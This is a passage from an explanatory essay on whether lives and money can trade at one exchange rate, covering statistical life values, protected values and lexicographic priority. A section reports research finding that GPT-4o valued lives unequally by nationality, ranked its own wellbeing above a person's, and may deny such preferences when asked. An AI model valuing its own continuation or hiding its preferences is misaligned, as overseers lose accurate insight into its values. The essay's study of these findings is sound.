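Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If death were like this, a gamble with any risk of death would be worse than the penny, but the same gamble without that risk would be better, so no probability would make the two equally good. The standard gamble would fail in the same way if any chance of saving the stranger were better than a guaranteed discount. One can still represent such an ordering by giving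 up continuity and assigning each outcome several numbers, compared in order of priority.

### Speed limits and small risks

People constantly accept small risks of death for small gains, as when they drive to a cheaper shop. Economists use such choices to estimate the monetary value of reductions in risk. The choices are also evidence that most people's preferences satisfy continuity in this range, though some people may treat a tiny risk as zero.

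Norcross uses a similar example to argue for a stronger conclusion. Raising a highway speed limit is sometimes better than leaving it alone, even though many people gain only convenience and a few die. If so, a death can't always be worse than any number of minor inconveniences. In *Pricelessness and Life*, Keating (2005) describes the same tension in accident law. Drawing on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, Keating explains that the law upholds the ideal that life is beyond price but also prices lives, because people have to trade safety against ordinary goods such as convenience.

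Critics can accept higher speed limits and still reject trading a life for discounts. Most drivers who face the extra risk also get shorter journeys, so each may expect to benefit, whereas the stranger gets nothing from the owner's discount. Officials who raise the limit don't know who will die, but the shopping agent would be leaving a particular person to die in front of it.

Keating resists the trade for a different reason in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, arguing that avoiding serious harm has priority over providing benefits because serious harm prevents people from pursuing a wide range of aims. Keating bases this priority on autonomy rather than wellbeing, and points out that American health, safety and environmental rules commonly require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Existing practice therefore gives mixed evidence about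 whether lives and conveniences trade at a single rate.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, tries to show that anyone who accepts such risks must also accept the trade. The argument has two premises:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they all have moderate headaches for 24 hours.

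By transitivity, it is better that one person dies than that five million people have the headaches. The first premise is hard to deny because the expected number of deaths among the five million is five, and if the risks are independent, there is only about a 4 percent chance that fewer than two people die.

The second premise is more doubtful. Most people with a bad headache would drive to a pharmacy despite the risk, which supports the premise, but what each person would accept individually is not necessarily better for all of them together. The earlier utilities for discounts show how someone could consistently accept one risk and reject a million of them. Suppose each discount comes with a 0.9-in-a-million risk of one death, and the losses from deaths add up. The first discount is worth the risk because it brings a gain of 0.000001 for an expected loss of 0.0000009. But a million such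 discounts bring a gain of only about 0.5 for an expected loss of 0.9, so the person would reject them as a package.

Norcross's conclusion is about which result is better, not which actions are permissible. Norcross acknowledges that someone could agree that a death is better than a vast number of headaches and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent the headaches. This reply is less useful for the shopping agent, which would be failing to save the stranger rather than killing anyone. Everyday risks make a good case for continuity, but a much weaker one for letting someone die for a large number of discounts.

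### What the numbers measure

Suppose a designer dislikes long shots and would give up a guaranteed discount only if the chance of saving a life were above one in 1,000. The standard gamble then makes saving the life worth 1,000 discounts, though the designer may believe it is worth far more. It is unclear whether the number measures how much better saving the life is or only the designer's dislike of long shots.

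Economists and philosophers have debated this problem in discussing the work of John Harsanyi, who used expected utility to argue for utilitarianism in the 1950s. His Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's ordering of lotteries satisfies the axioms, and that the overall ordering does too. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. One can then represent overall good as a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

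Harsanyi's other argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, imagines someone who has an equal chance of being each person in society. Suppose a million shoppers can each get a 20-euro discount if one stranger is left to die. The observer would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being the stranger, and would otherwise get the discount. An observer who would accept a slightly larger risk of death for 20 euros should prefer the discounts. Harsanyi thought such preferences showed what was morally better, so this reasoning turns an attitude to personal risk into an exchange rate between different people's goods.

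#### The objection from Sen and Weymark

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure wellbeing. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes his complaint that in Harsanyi's result "There is no independent concept of individual utilities". The utilities predict choices between lotteries, but classical utilitarians wanted to add up how well people's lives go, an aim that long predates axioms for lotteries.

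John Weymark, another economist, added that the choice of numbers is arbitrary even as a description of preferences. One could replace the utilities 1, 0.000001 and 0 with their square roots, 1, 0.001 and 0, and evaluate a gamble by squaring the new numbers, taking their probability-weighted average, and then taking the square root. This ranks every gamble exactly as before, but the life appears to be worth 1,000 discounts rather than a million. The axioms concern only the ranking of gambles, so they give no reason to prefer the original numbers as a measure of how much better the life is.

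Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He thought it was pointless to refuse to call these utilities measures of welfare if society should choose its policies by adding them up. Sen thought people could judge the size of gains in welfare by introspection, without considering gambles.

#### Two defences of Harsanyi

Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "wellbeing". A cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide if the phrase refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to the area of a face or the volume. The phrase has no exact meaning until someone chooses one. Greaves tentatively concludes that the same was true of "wellbeing" before the 1940s. People could often tell which of two lives was better, but their use of the word didn't settle how to measure the difference.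 If so, Harsanyi could make the word more precise by tying it to gambles, without confusing two existing quantities.

Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. If happiness were all that mattered and came in a finite number of steps, one could measure the distance between two states by counting the steps between them. Or happiness might depend on some physical quantity in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire, which could then serve as the scale. These proposals rely on doubtful or unsettled assumptions, but they show that gambles are not the only conceivable way to measure distances between states.

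Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently, by starting with the independent measure that Sen said was missing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who gives each person *i* a level of wellbeing, *wᵢ*, and ranks certain outcomes by the sum of these levels. They assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then represents the same ranking by a sum of gamble-based utilities, *fᵢ*(*wᵢ*). Since both sums rank certain outcomes identically, some increasing function *f* must connect them:

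f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ).

When the functions are continuous and people's wellbeing can vary enough, this equation holds only if every *fᵢ* is a straight line with the same slope. Each person's gamble-based utility then gives the same ratios of differences as the independent measure of wellbeing. If saving a person's life raises their wellbeing a million times as much as a discount does, a one-in-a-million chance of being saved is as good for them as the discount.

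This result answers Sen only if the utilitarian accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Greaves reports that people who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject one of these conditions, the principle that a lottery is better overall whenever it is better for each person in advance. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to meet Sen's objection, not to prove utilitarianism. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark reconsidered another defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He conceded that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still found the defence inadequate on normative grounds.

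The shopping agent's designer could avoid part of this problem by ranking gambles by how good they are, as Greaves does, instead of by what the owner prefers. The callous owner's attitude to strangers would then not affect *p*. But the designer would still have to judge what chance of saving a life is morally as good as a discount, and could not infer the answer from anyone's choices.

To weigh the stranger's life against the owner's discount, the designer also has to decide how a unit on one person's utility scale compares with a unit on the other's. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument supports only a *weighted* sum of people's wellbeing, because gambles evaluated separately for each person do not provide a common unit. Suppose one gamble shows that the owner's survival is worth a million discounts to the owner, and another shows the same for the stranger. The designer could still multiply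 all the stranger's utilities by ten without changing how any gamble ranks for the stranger.

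## Estimating exchange rates from choices

A transport ministry deciding whether to pay for crash barriers needs an exchange rate between lives and money, even if philosophers haven't agreed on a common unit. Economists estimate this rate from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Money looks like the shared unit that the owner's and the stranger's gambles lacked, since both people can pay in it.

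### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a crash barrier would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay up to 100 dollars for it. The barrier would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay up to 10 million dollars for it. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. Dividing one person's 100 dollars by the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk gives the same figure.

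Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them in surveys or by studying markets, especially the labour market. Suppose one job pays 1,000 dollars a year more than an otherwise similar job but carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. A worker who finds the two equally attractive also has a rate of 10 million dollars. This inference is valid only if the worker knows the risk and could have taken the safer job.

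The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was 9.1 million, and the department adjusts it each year for changes in prices and real incomes. At the current rate, a life is worth 710,000 discounts of 20 dollars, so a shopping agent that used this rate would give up one such discount for any chance of saving a life above one in 710,000.

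#### Why it is not the price of a person

A person who pays 100 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk has not offered to die for 10 million dollars. Imagine someone with *w* = 2 million dollars to spend over a lifetime, who cares about nothing that happens after their death. Being alive with a given sum has a utility equal to the fifth root of that sum, and death has a utility of 0. To remove a risk *q*, this person would pay at most the amount *x* for which

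(w − x)^(1/5) = (1 − q) × w^(1/5).

To accept the same risk, they would demand at least the amount *y* for which

(1 − q) × (w + y)^(1/5) = w^(1/5).

| Risk of death | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to accept it | Risk times 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 10 | $819,000 | $1,387,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $1,937,500 | $62,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
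| Certain death | $2,000,000 | No sum is enough | $10,000,000 |

The three amounts agree for the tiny risk but diverge for larger ones, because people can't pay more than they have and money can't compensate someone who won't live to spend it. The rate of 10 million dollars therefore describes how this person trades money against small risks. It may not apply to the stranger in the shopping agent example, whose risk isn't small.

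The stranger's case also doesn't involve one person buying their own safety, since the owner would lose the money and the stranger would be saved. An official who uses the figure of 14.2 million dollars to choose between barriers isn't obviously committed to leaving a trapped miner underground because the rescue would cost 15 million. A cost-benefit analyst could reply that the same 15 million would save more than one life if spent on barriers. That reply is serious only if the money would otherwise go to barriers rather than to something like discounts.

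#### Income

In the model above, the rate for small risks is always five times the person's lifetime resources. If the same person had 4 million dollars, the rate would double to 20 million. The rate rises mainly because an extra dollar has about 43 percent less utility for the richer version of this person, so they give up dollars more easily. Staying alive has only about 15 percent more utility for them.

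A high figure for a rich person therefore mainly reflects how little each dollar is worth to them. The Department of Transportation publishes one national figure for each year, which keeps its analysts from favouring roads through wealthy districts for this reason. A shopping agent that estimated a separate figure for every stranger would stop more readily to help those who were well dressed. Money also fails as a common unit, because giving up 100 dollars is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one.

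### An agency stops pricing deaths

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped calculating the monetary value of saving lives when it sets rules on two major pollutants, fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). It had valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million, according to the New York Times, as cited in Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*.

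The agency gave uncertainty as its reason. In an economic analysis that Newsday quotes, it complained that exact estimates led the public to think the agency understood the monetary effects better than it did. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* answers that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis. An agency unsure whether an avoided death is worth 5 or 15 million dollars can publish both figures, which would show readers how unsure it is.

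Critics' claim that the EPA now values a human life at zero fits any total that counts compliance costs in dollars and leaves out the deaths, but it oversimplifies the agency's decisions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency will still quantify reductions in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits.

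Even if officials leave the dollar value of preventing a death out of their analysis, their choices imply one. Suppose a rule would cost industry 1 billion dollars and prevent 200 deaths, with nothing else at stake. Officials who adopt the rule act as if preventing a death is worth at least 5 million dollars, and officials who reject it act as if it is worth at most that much. Enough decisions like this would narrow the range or show that the officials were inconsistent.

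### Why "lives matter more than money" fixes no weight

To compare options on several criteria, decision analysts often give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) describes these weights in the usual way, as the relative importance of each criterion. This seems to imply that anyone who thinks lives matter more than money should give lives the larger weight.

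The weight on lives depends on which options are being compared. The analyst typically scores the worst level of each criterion 0 and the best level 1, so the weight on lives measures the value of moving from the most deaths to the fewest among those options. That difference could be two deaths or fifty.

*Swing weighting* makes each criterion's range explicit. The analyst asks the decision-maker to imagine an option that is worst on every criterion and to say which criterion they would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. The decision-maker scores every other swing in proportion to its value, and the analyst divides each score by the total to get the weights.

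Suppose a council is comparing road designs whose costs differ by up to 100 million dollars. The council has decided to value each avoided death at 10 million dollars, and it values both avoided deaths and dollars in direct proportion to their number.

| Deaths avoided, worst to best design | Value of that swing | Value of the cost swing | Weight on lives | Weight on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
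| 0 to 2 | $20 million | $100 million | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 0 to 50 | $500 million | $100 million | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The council values lives and money the same way in both rows, but the correct weight on lives is five times as large in the second. If the council used the second row's weights in the first problem, two avoided deaths would count for five times as much as 100 million dollars. It would then pay up to 250 million dollars to avoid one death, which is 25 times the rate it had settled on, without anyone having decided to change that rate.

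People make this mistake even when they can see the ranges. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that decision-makers did not adjust their weights properly when experimenters changed the range of a criterion.

For the shopping agent, the relevant range is enormous because it runs from the stranger's death to the stranger's survival. The range would be tiny if the stranger only looked a little pale and stopping would lower their risk of death by one in a million. At the Department of Transportation's rate, that reduction is worth $14.20, less than a $20 discount. An owner who believes lives matter more than money can tell the agent to keep walking past the pale stranger without contradicting themselves.

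### People who refuse to trade

Swing weighting depends on the decision-maker's willingness to answer, and many people will not say how much money equals a life. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied this attitude in *Protected Values* (1997). Their participants read about actions such as destroying natural forests so that species die out, or refusing a transplant to someone who cannot afford it. For each action, they could say that they did not object, that it was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that it was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Baron and Spranca called a value *protected* if the person gave the last answer.

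In their experiments, people who refused a trade tended to be angry at the idea of one and to deny, wishfully, that anyone would ever need to make one. They also tended to be insensitive to quantity, judging a small violation to be as bad as a large one. The program MoralDM builds this pattern into its model of sacred values. If this insensitivity were real and general, no exchange rate could describe these people, because any rate implies that two losses are worse than one.

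Later work only partly supports the finding that people who hold protected values are less sensitive to quantity. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) measured preferences with two procedures. One replicated the earlier result, but in the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity. Bartels and Medin suggest that the outcome depends on where the procedure directs people's attention.

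#### The hospital administrator

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) studied how people react when someone else considers such a trade. Some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a *taboo trade-off* because it sets a sacred value against a secular one. Others read about a *tragic trade-off*, in which the administrator could save either Johnny or another equally sick boy. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether the administrator found the decision easy or agonised over it, which made eight versions of the story.

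Participants were angrier at the administrator who chose the money than at the one who chose Johnny. But they thought worse of an administrator who saved Johnny after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. In the tragic version, long deliberation improved the administrator's reputation.

Offers of money can provoke the same anger outside the laboratory. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians. Among participants who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding a material incentive to the deal increased support for violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced that support.

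#### What a refusal is evidence of

The administrator saves Johnny in two of the versions, so the extra anger at the slow decision must be about what the hesitation reveals rather than the outcome. One explanation is that people have an exchange rate between lives and money but find it offensive to consult it in public. However, someone who believes that no sum could equal a child's life would also distrust an administrator who needed time to think. The experiment shows that people punish deliberation, which both explanations predict.

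Baron and Leshner (2000) tested the refusals more directly in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* Participants became less absolute after trying to think of counterexamples. They were also willing to accept some harm to a value they had called absolute if the harm was unlikely and small compared with the benefit. Many refusals, then, overstate what the person believes. An absolutist could reply that the experimenters had worn people down, or that people round very small risks down to zero. Neither reply accounts for the effect of the counterexamples, since a good counterexample is a reason to change one's mind.

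The wording of the hospital story also matters. A million dollars could treat other patients, but the story lists equipment and salaries instead. People who condemn the administrator for choosing equipment may not object to a hospital budget that turns down one very expensive treatment to fund many cheaper ones, because they would see that as a choice between lives.

Refusals still make it hard to set the agent's rate by survey. Suppose ten people in a hundred answer that no number of discounts equals a life. Counting their answers as infinite makes the mean infinite, and dropping them removes the respondents who favour the stranger most. The median is still usable if more than half of the respondents give a number.

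### Rates inferred from language models

Economists infer people's exchange rates from their choices, and researchers have begun to do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from text and human feedback, so they have no utility table to inspect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct one from the models' answers.

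The researchers described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". In one question, option A was that OpenAI's model weights escape permanent deletion, and option B was that "you" save a child from terminal illness. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a letter. Their main set contained 500 outcomes, from getting a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth.

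To turn these answers into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the answers. The larger models' answers fitted well, and fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples from the largest models violated transitivity.

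For quantities of a good, they fitted a curve to the averages:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where *N* might be the number of people from one country who survive. An exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which two such curves have the same height. On this basis, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

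#### What the fitted numbers can carry

Distances on this scale come from how reliably the model picks one option over another, which may not measure how much better it rates that option. If a model always chooses saving a life over getting a discount, the gap must be large, but a gap of 5 fits its choices almost as well as a gap of 50. To place both outcomes on the scale, the researchers would need a chain of outcomes in between, close enough together that the model's choice between neighbors varies.

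The logarithm also makes going from 1 survivor to 2 worth as much as going from 100 to 200, and it is undefined at zero survivors. This is a problem because the exchange rate between a life and a discount compares each with getting neither, which requires a utility for zero survivors.

The estimated exchange rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on the gap between the utility curves. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and are separated by a gap *g*, the rate between their citizens' lives is *e*^(*g*/*a*). With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10 to 1. If a new wording halves the gap, the rate falls to its square root, about 3.2 to 1.

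Mazeika and colleagues checked whether changes of wording affected their utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question within pages of software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with each other. But these correlations compare whole lists of utilities, so they can stay high even if the small gaps between nationalities shrink or grow. The checks are therefore good evidence that the ranking is stable, but weak evidence for the 10 to 1 exchange rate.

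#### Offering the models a way out

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the unequal rates came from forcing a choice. It presented GPT-4o with every pair of the 11 countries in both orders, once using a four-point scale with no neutral option and once using a five-point scale that included "No preference". On the four-point scale, the model again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all the countries got the same score.

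Neutral answers were also common in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which let 24 models answer that two options were equally good or that it depended. The share of stated preferences that were neutral ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that an indifferent model tends to pick the same letter whichever option it labels, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. If the model were indifferent between nationalities, its choices should therefore have averaged to even splits, and they did not.

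The two results are compatible if the model has a slight lean that it doesn't express when a neutral answer is available. A person might likewise lean towards their compatriots in a forced choice and still sincerely endorse equality. An agent's designer mainly needs to know which of these tendencies controls what the agent does, and neither questionnaire settles that.

The original question also doesn't specify that the people in the other option will die, which a rescuer would need to know. It asks which state of the world the model prefers, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and respond to whatever else each one implies about the world.

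#### Testing the models' consistency

An exchange rate makes sense only if more of a good thing counts for more. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each a statement from the earlier study rewritten in seven versions, from least to most worth choosing. Models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if it never chose the ladder's statement less often as the statement improved.

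GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of these comparisons when it answered immediately and 58.6 percent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, passing 54.1 and 74.3 percent. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole ladder against that alternative. The test also left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so it doesn't directly show whether a model prefers saving ten lives to saving five. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a utility function fitted to one set of statements will predict choices about slightly different ones.

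*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) provides another test, using prices. It asked models what price change would make a user indifferent between two offers. If each item has a stable dollar value, the answers must add up. For example, if A is worth 10 dollars more than B, and B is worth 5 dollars more than C, then A must be worth 15 dollars more than C. The models' answers did not add up in this way.

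Rewording a scenario affects some models much more than others. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for features of a hotel room and then paraphrased the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates stayed fairly steady, GPT-4o's varied more, and some of Llama 3.3 70B's became negative, as if the model would pay to avoid a view.

The most favourable result comes from *EconEvals* (2025), which inferred interest rates from six models' choices between money now and money later. Across 36 versions of the prompt, the choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in these rates, and the wording had no significant effect. But the versions differed only in the names of the people involved, and trading money now for money later is far more familiar than trading the lives of one nationality for those of another.

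A model's preferences might also be consistent without influencing what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, mostly over saving lives across different religions, countries and species. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 percent.

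The models' stated preferences did not match their effort, but this gap is less informative about trade-offs because the models could write a better essay without giving up anything they had ranked. A shopping agent that works equally hard for every cause could still choose the wrong person to save.

### Inferring a rate from behaviour

Bontempi's Ethics2vec looks at an agent's actions instead of using questionnaires. For example, a self-driving car must decide whether to brake for an object ahead. It can mistakenly brake for a plastic bag or fail to brake for a pedestrian. The car computes a score from its sensor data and brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold saves more pedestrians but also causes more unnecessary stops.

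Bontempi assumes that the designer chose the threshold with the lowest average loss. At that threshold, a small change must cost as much through one kind of mistake as it saves through the other. This gives

L(FP) / L(FN) = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P₁ / P₀).

L(FP) is the loss from braking for a harmless object, and L(FN) is the loss from failing to brake for a pedestrian. TPR is the share of pedestrians for whom the car brakes, and FPR is the share of harmless objects for which it brakes. P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of pedestrians and harmless objects.

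Suppose the car meets 100 pedestrians and 9,900 bags. Slightly lowering the threshold would raise TPR by one percentage point and FPR by five, so the car would brake for one more pedestrian and make 495 more pointless stops. If the current threshold is optimal, missing one pedestrian must count as much as 495 pointless stops. The formula gives the same ratio, since 0.2 × 100/9,900 = 1/495.

The same reasoning works for continuous choices such as speed. If driving slightly faster raises the probability of an accident by 0.001 and lowers the probability of arriving late by 0.02, a driver who is content with the current speed treats an accident as 20 times as bad as lateness. Bontempi simulated 20 braking agents with known loss ratios and recovered those ratios from their behaviour, then applied the method to ten speed policies for a 250-kilometre journey.

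The simulated braking agents minimised a weighted loss because Bontempi had built them that way. Real cars may have a badly chosen threshold, and anyone using the method would then mistake an engineering error for a moral view. A similar mistake is possible in Bontempi's own example, in which a car trained in the Arizona desert drives through crowded Naples. A local driver who accepts the car's style is said to put a lower weight on human life than its designers did, but the driver may instead not know how dangerous that style is in Naples.

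The method also can't show that an agent has no exchange rate, because it assumes a weighted sum and so converts any threshold into a ratio. Suppose the shopping agent stops only when the chance of saving someone is above one in 1,000. Ethics2vec would put the value of a life at 1,000 discounts, even if the programmer chose that threshold to keep the agent from disturbing people asleep on benches.

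### The rate revealed and the right rate

A *revealed* rate describes the trades a person, an agency or a machine makes or says it would make, while the *right* rate, if there is one, describes the trades it ought to make. Evidence about the revealed rate is evidence about the right rate only if there is some further reason to trust the chooser.

When a machine makes the choices, almost everyone sees that the exchange rate they imply may not be the right one. Few people who read that GPT-4o would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life concluded that Japanese lives might be worth ten times as much. Mazeika and colleagues call the result a morally concerning bias, and a rate can be biased only by comparison with a better one. Their standard, that nationality shouldn't affect the value of a life, did not come from anyone's choices in the experiment.

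Their proposed remedy is again based on choices. They retrained a small model to match the share of votes each option received in a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six citizens based on census profiles. This might make the model's values more representative, but it can't show that the assembly is right. Baum and Slavkovik identified the same limit in polling real people, and simulated citizens have less authority than real ones.

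The case for using the rates people reveal through their choices is strongest when they pay for their own safety. If residents would rather keep their 100 dollars than have a crash barrier, a planner who builds it with their money anyway must justify overruling them. Respect for their choice is a reason to use their rate, whether or not it is the best one. That reason is weaker when the residents are poor or misinformed, and it disappears when one person keeps the money and another bears the risk.

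The owner and the stranger are in that last position, and the stranger hasn't agreed to anything. The agent therefore can't use a value of 14.2 million dollars to determine what it owes the stranger, but its designer can use that value to detect a bad setting. If the agent walks past someone with a 1 percent chance of recovery to save 20 euros, it treats a life as worth at most 2,000 euros. People's choices about their own small risks imply a figure thousands of times higher, so the designer can reject this rate without knowing the right one.

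## Giving lives strict priority

People who say that no number of discounts equals a life want a rule without an exchange rate between lives and money. The simplest such rule ranks options by lives first, and by money only when they are equally good for lives. Philosophers call this strict priority, or *lexicographic* priority. The second name comes from how dictionaries order words, by the second letter only when the first letters match.

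### Lives in one column, money in another

The designer gives each outcome a pair of numbers, lives saved and euros saved. "Both" becomes (1, 20), "life only" (1, 0), "discount only" (0, 20) and "neither" (0, 0). The outcome that saves more lives is better, however many euros the other saves. If two outcomes save the same number of lives, the one that saves more euros is better. Similarly, when comparing longer lists, the better one has the larger number at the first entry where they differ.

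A million discounts give (0, 20,000,000), which still ranks below (1, 0). The firefighting robot that put employees' safety first and damage second followed this rule. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares the probability-weighted averages in each column. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving the stranger gives (0.000000001, 0), which beats a guaranteed discount.

This kind of scale allows more changes to its numbers than an interval scale does. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, one can rescale each column by a positive factor, shift it by a constant, and add any multiple of the lives column to the money column. If a designer adds 500 to the money entry for every life saved, "life only" becomes (1, 500) and "both" becomes (1, 520). No comparison changes, because the agent uses the second entry only when the first entries are equal. Asking how many euros a life is worth is therefore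 meaningless on this scale.

### Why one real number can't always replace the pair

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used lexicographic order to show that some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function, meaning no formula that gives each option a single number and keeps the order. Suppose lexicographic order did have a utility function *U*(*x*, *m*), where the expected number of lives *x* and the money *m* can be any real numbers.

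- For every *x*, one more euro is better, so *U*(*x*, 1) is greater than *U*(*x*, 0). Some fraction lies between these two numbers. Call it *q*(*x*).
- If *y* is greater than *x*, then *U*(*y*, 0) is greater than *U*(*x*, 1), because lives come first. So *q*(*y*) is greater than *q*(*x*).
- Every real number *x* therefore has a fraction of its own. But one can list all the fractions one after another, and no such list can contain all the real numbers. There are too few fractions, so *U* cannot exist.

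The proof needs a continuous range of values in the lives column. If the agent compared only certain outcomes, with whole numbers of lives *L*, this formula would keep the order:

U = L + m / (2 × (1 + |m|)).

The money term always lies between −½ and ½, so it can never outweigh a whole life. However, an agent that maximised the expected value of *U* would not give lives strict priority. A 20-euro discount adds about 0.476, so the agent would take the discount rather than give a stranger a 47 percent chance of recovery. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected number of lives saved can take any value between 0 and 1, and Debreu's problem arises again.

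### Expected utility without continuity

Strict priority violates only one of the four axioms behind the standard gamble, continuity. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what the other three imply, also in 1954. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, an ordering of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of *d* utilities such that comparing expected utilities lexicographically reproduces the ordering. If continuity also holds, one utility per outcome is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Otherwise each outcome needs at least two.

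A designer who refuses to set any exchange rate between lives and discounts can therefore still have preferences about gambles that are consistent by the standard of those three axioms. Anyone who claims that the designer must have an implicit rate needs a separate argument for continuity.

Mathematicians can also write the pair as one number, using an *infinitesimal* ε that is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The outcome (1, 20) becomes 1 + 20ε. The total value of the discounts stays below 1, however many there are. This notation puts both goods on a single scale, but the scale extends beyond the real numbers, and the exchange rate between the goods is infinite.

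### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries the list needs or what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues specify both for a simple case, with AI safety in mind. They treat one outcome as infinitely bad. Their Safety First axiom requires any lottery with a chance of that outcome, however small, to be worse than every lottery without it. This rules out continuity, which also failed in the earlier case, where no gamble between 100 pounds and death was exactly as good as a penny.

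Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for lotteries that contain only safe outcomes. Each safe outcome then gets the pair (0, *u*), where *u* is an ordinary utility, and the infinitely bad outcome gets (−1, 0). A lottery's expected first entry is minus the probability of the infinitely bad outcome. The table applies this to three ways of running an errand, counting one euro as one unit of utility.

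| Route | Risk of a death | Saving if nobody dies | Expected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1% | 20 euros | (−0.01, 19.8) |
| Back road | 1% | 5 euros | (−0.01, 4.95) |
| Footpath | 0.9% | nothing | (−0.009, 0) |

The footpath comes first, then the main road, then the back road. Money decides only between the two roads, which are equally dangerous.

The model has only one level of disaster, so ten deaths are no worse than one. An agent with these utilities would have no reason to rescue the larger of two groups if someone would die either way. A first entry that counts deaths would solve this. Hausner's theorem allows such an entry, but the model's assumptions don't.

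#### Rewards along the way

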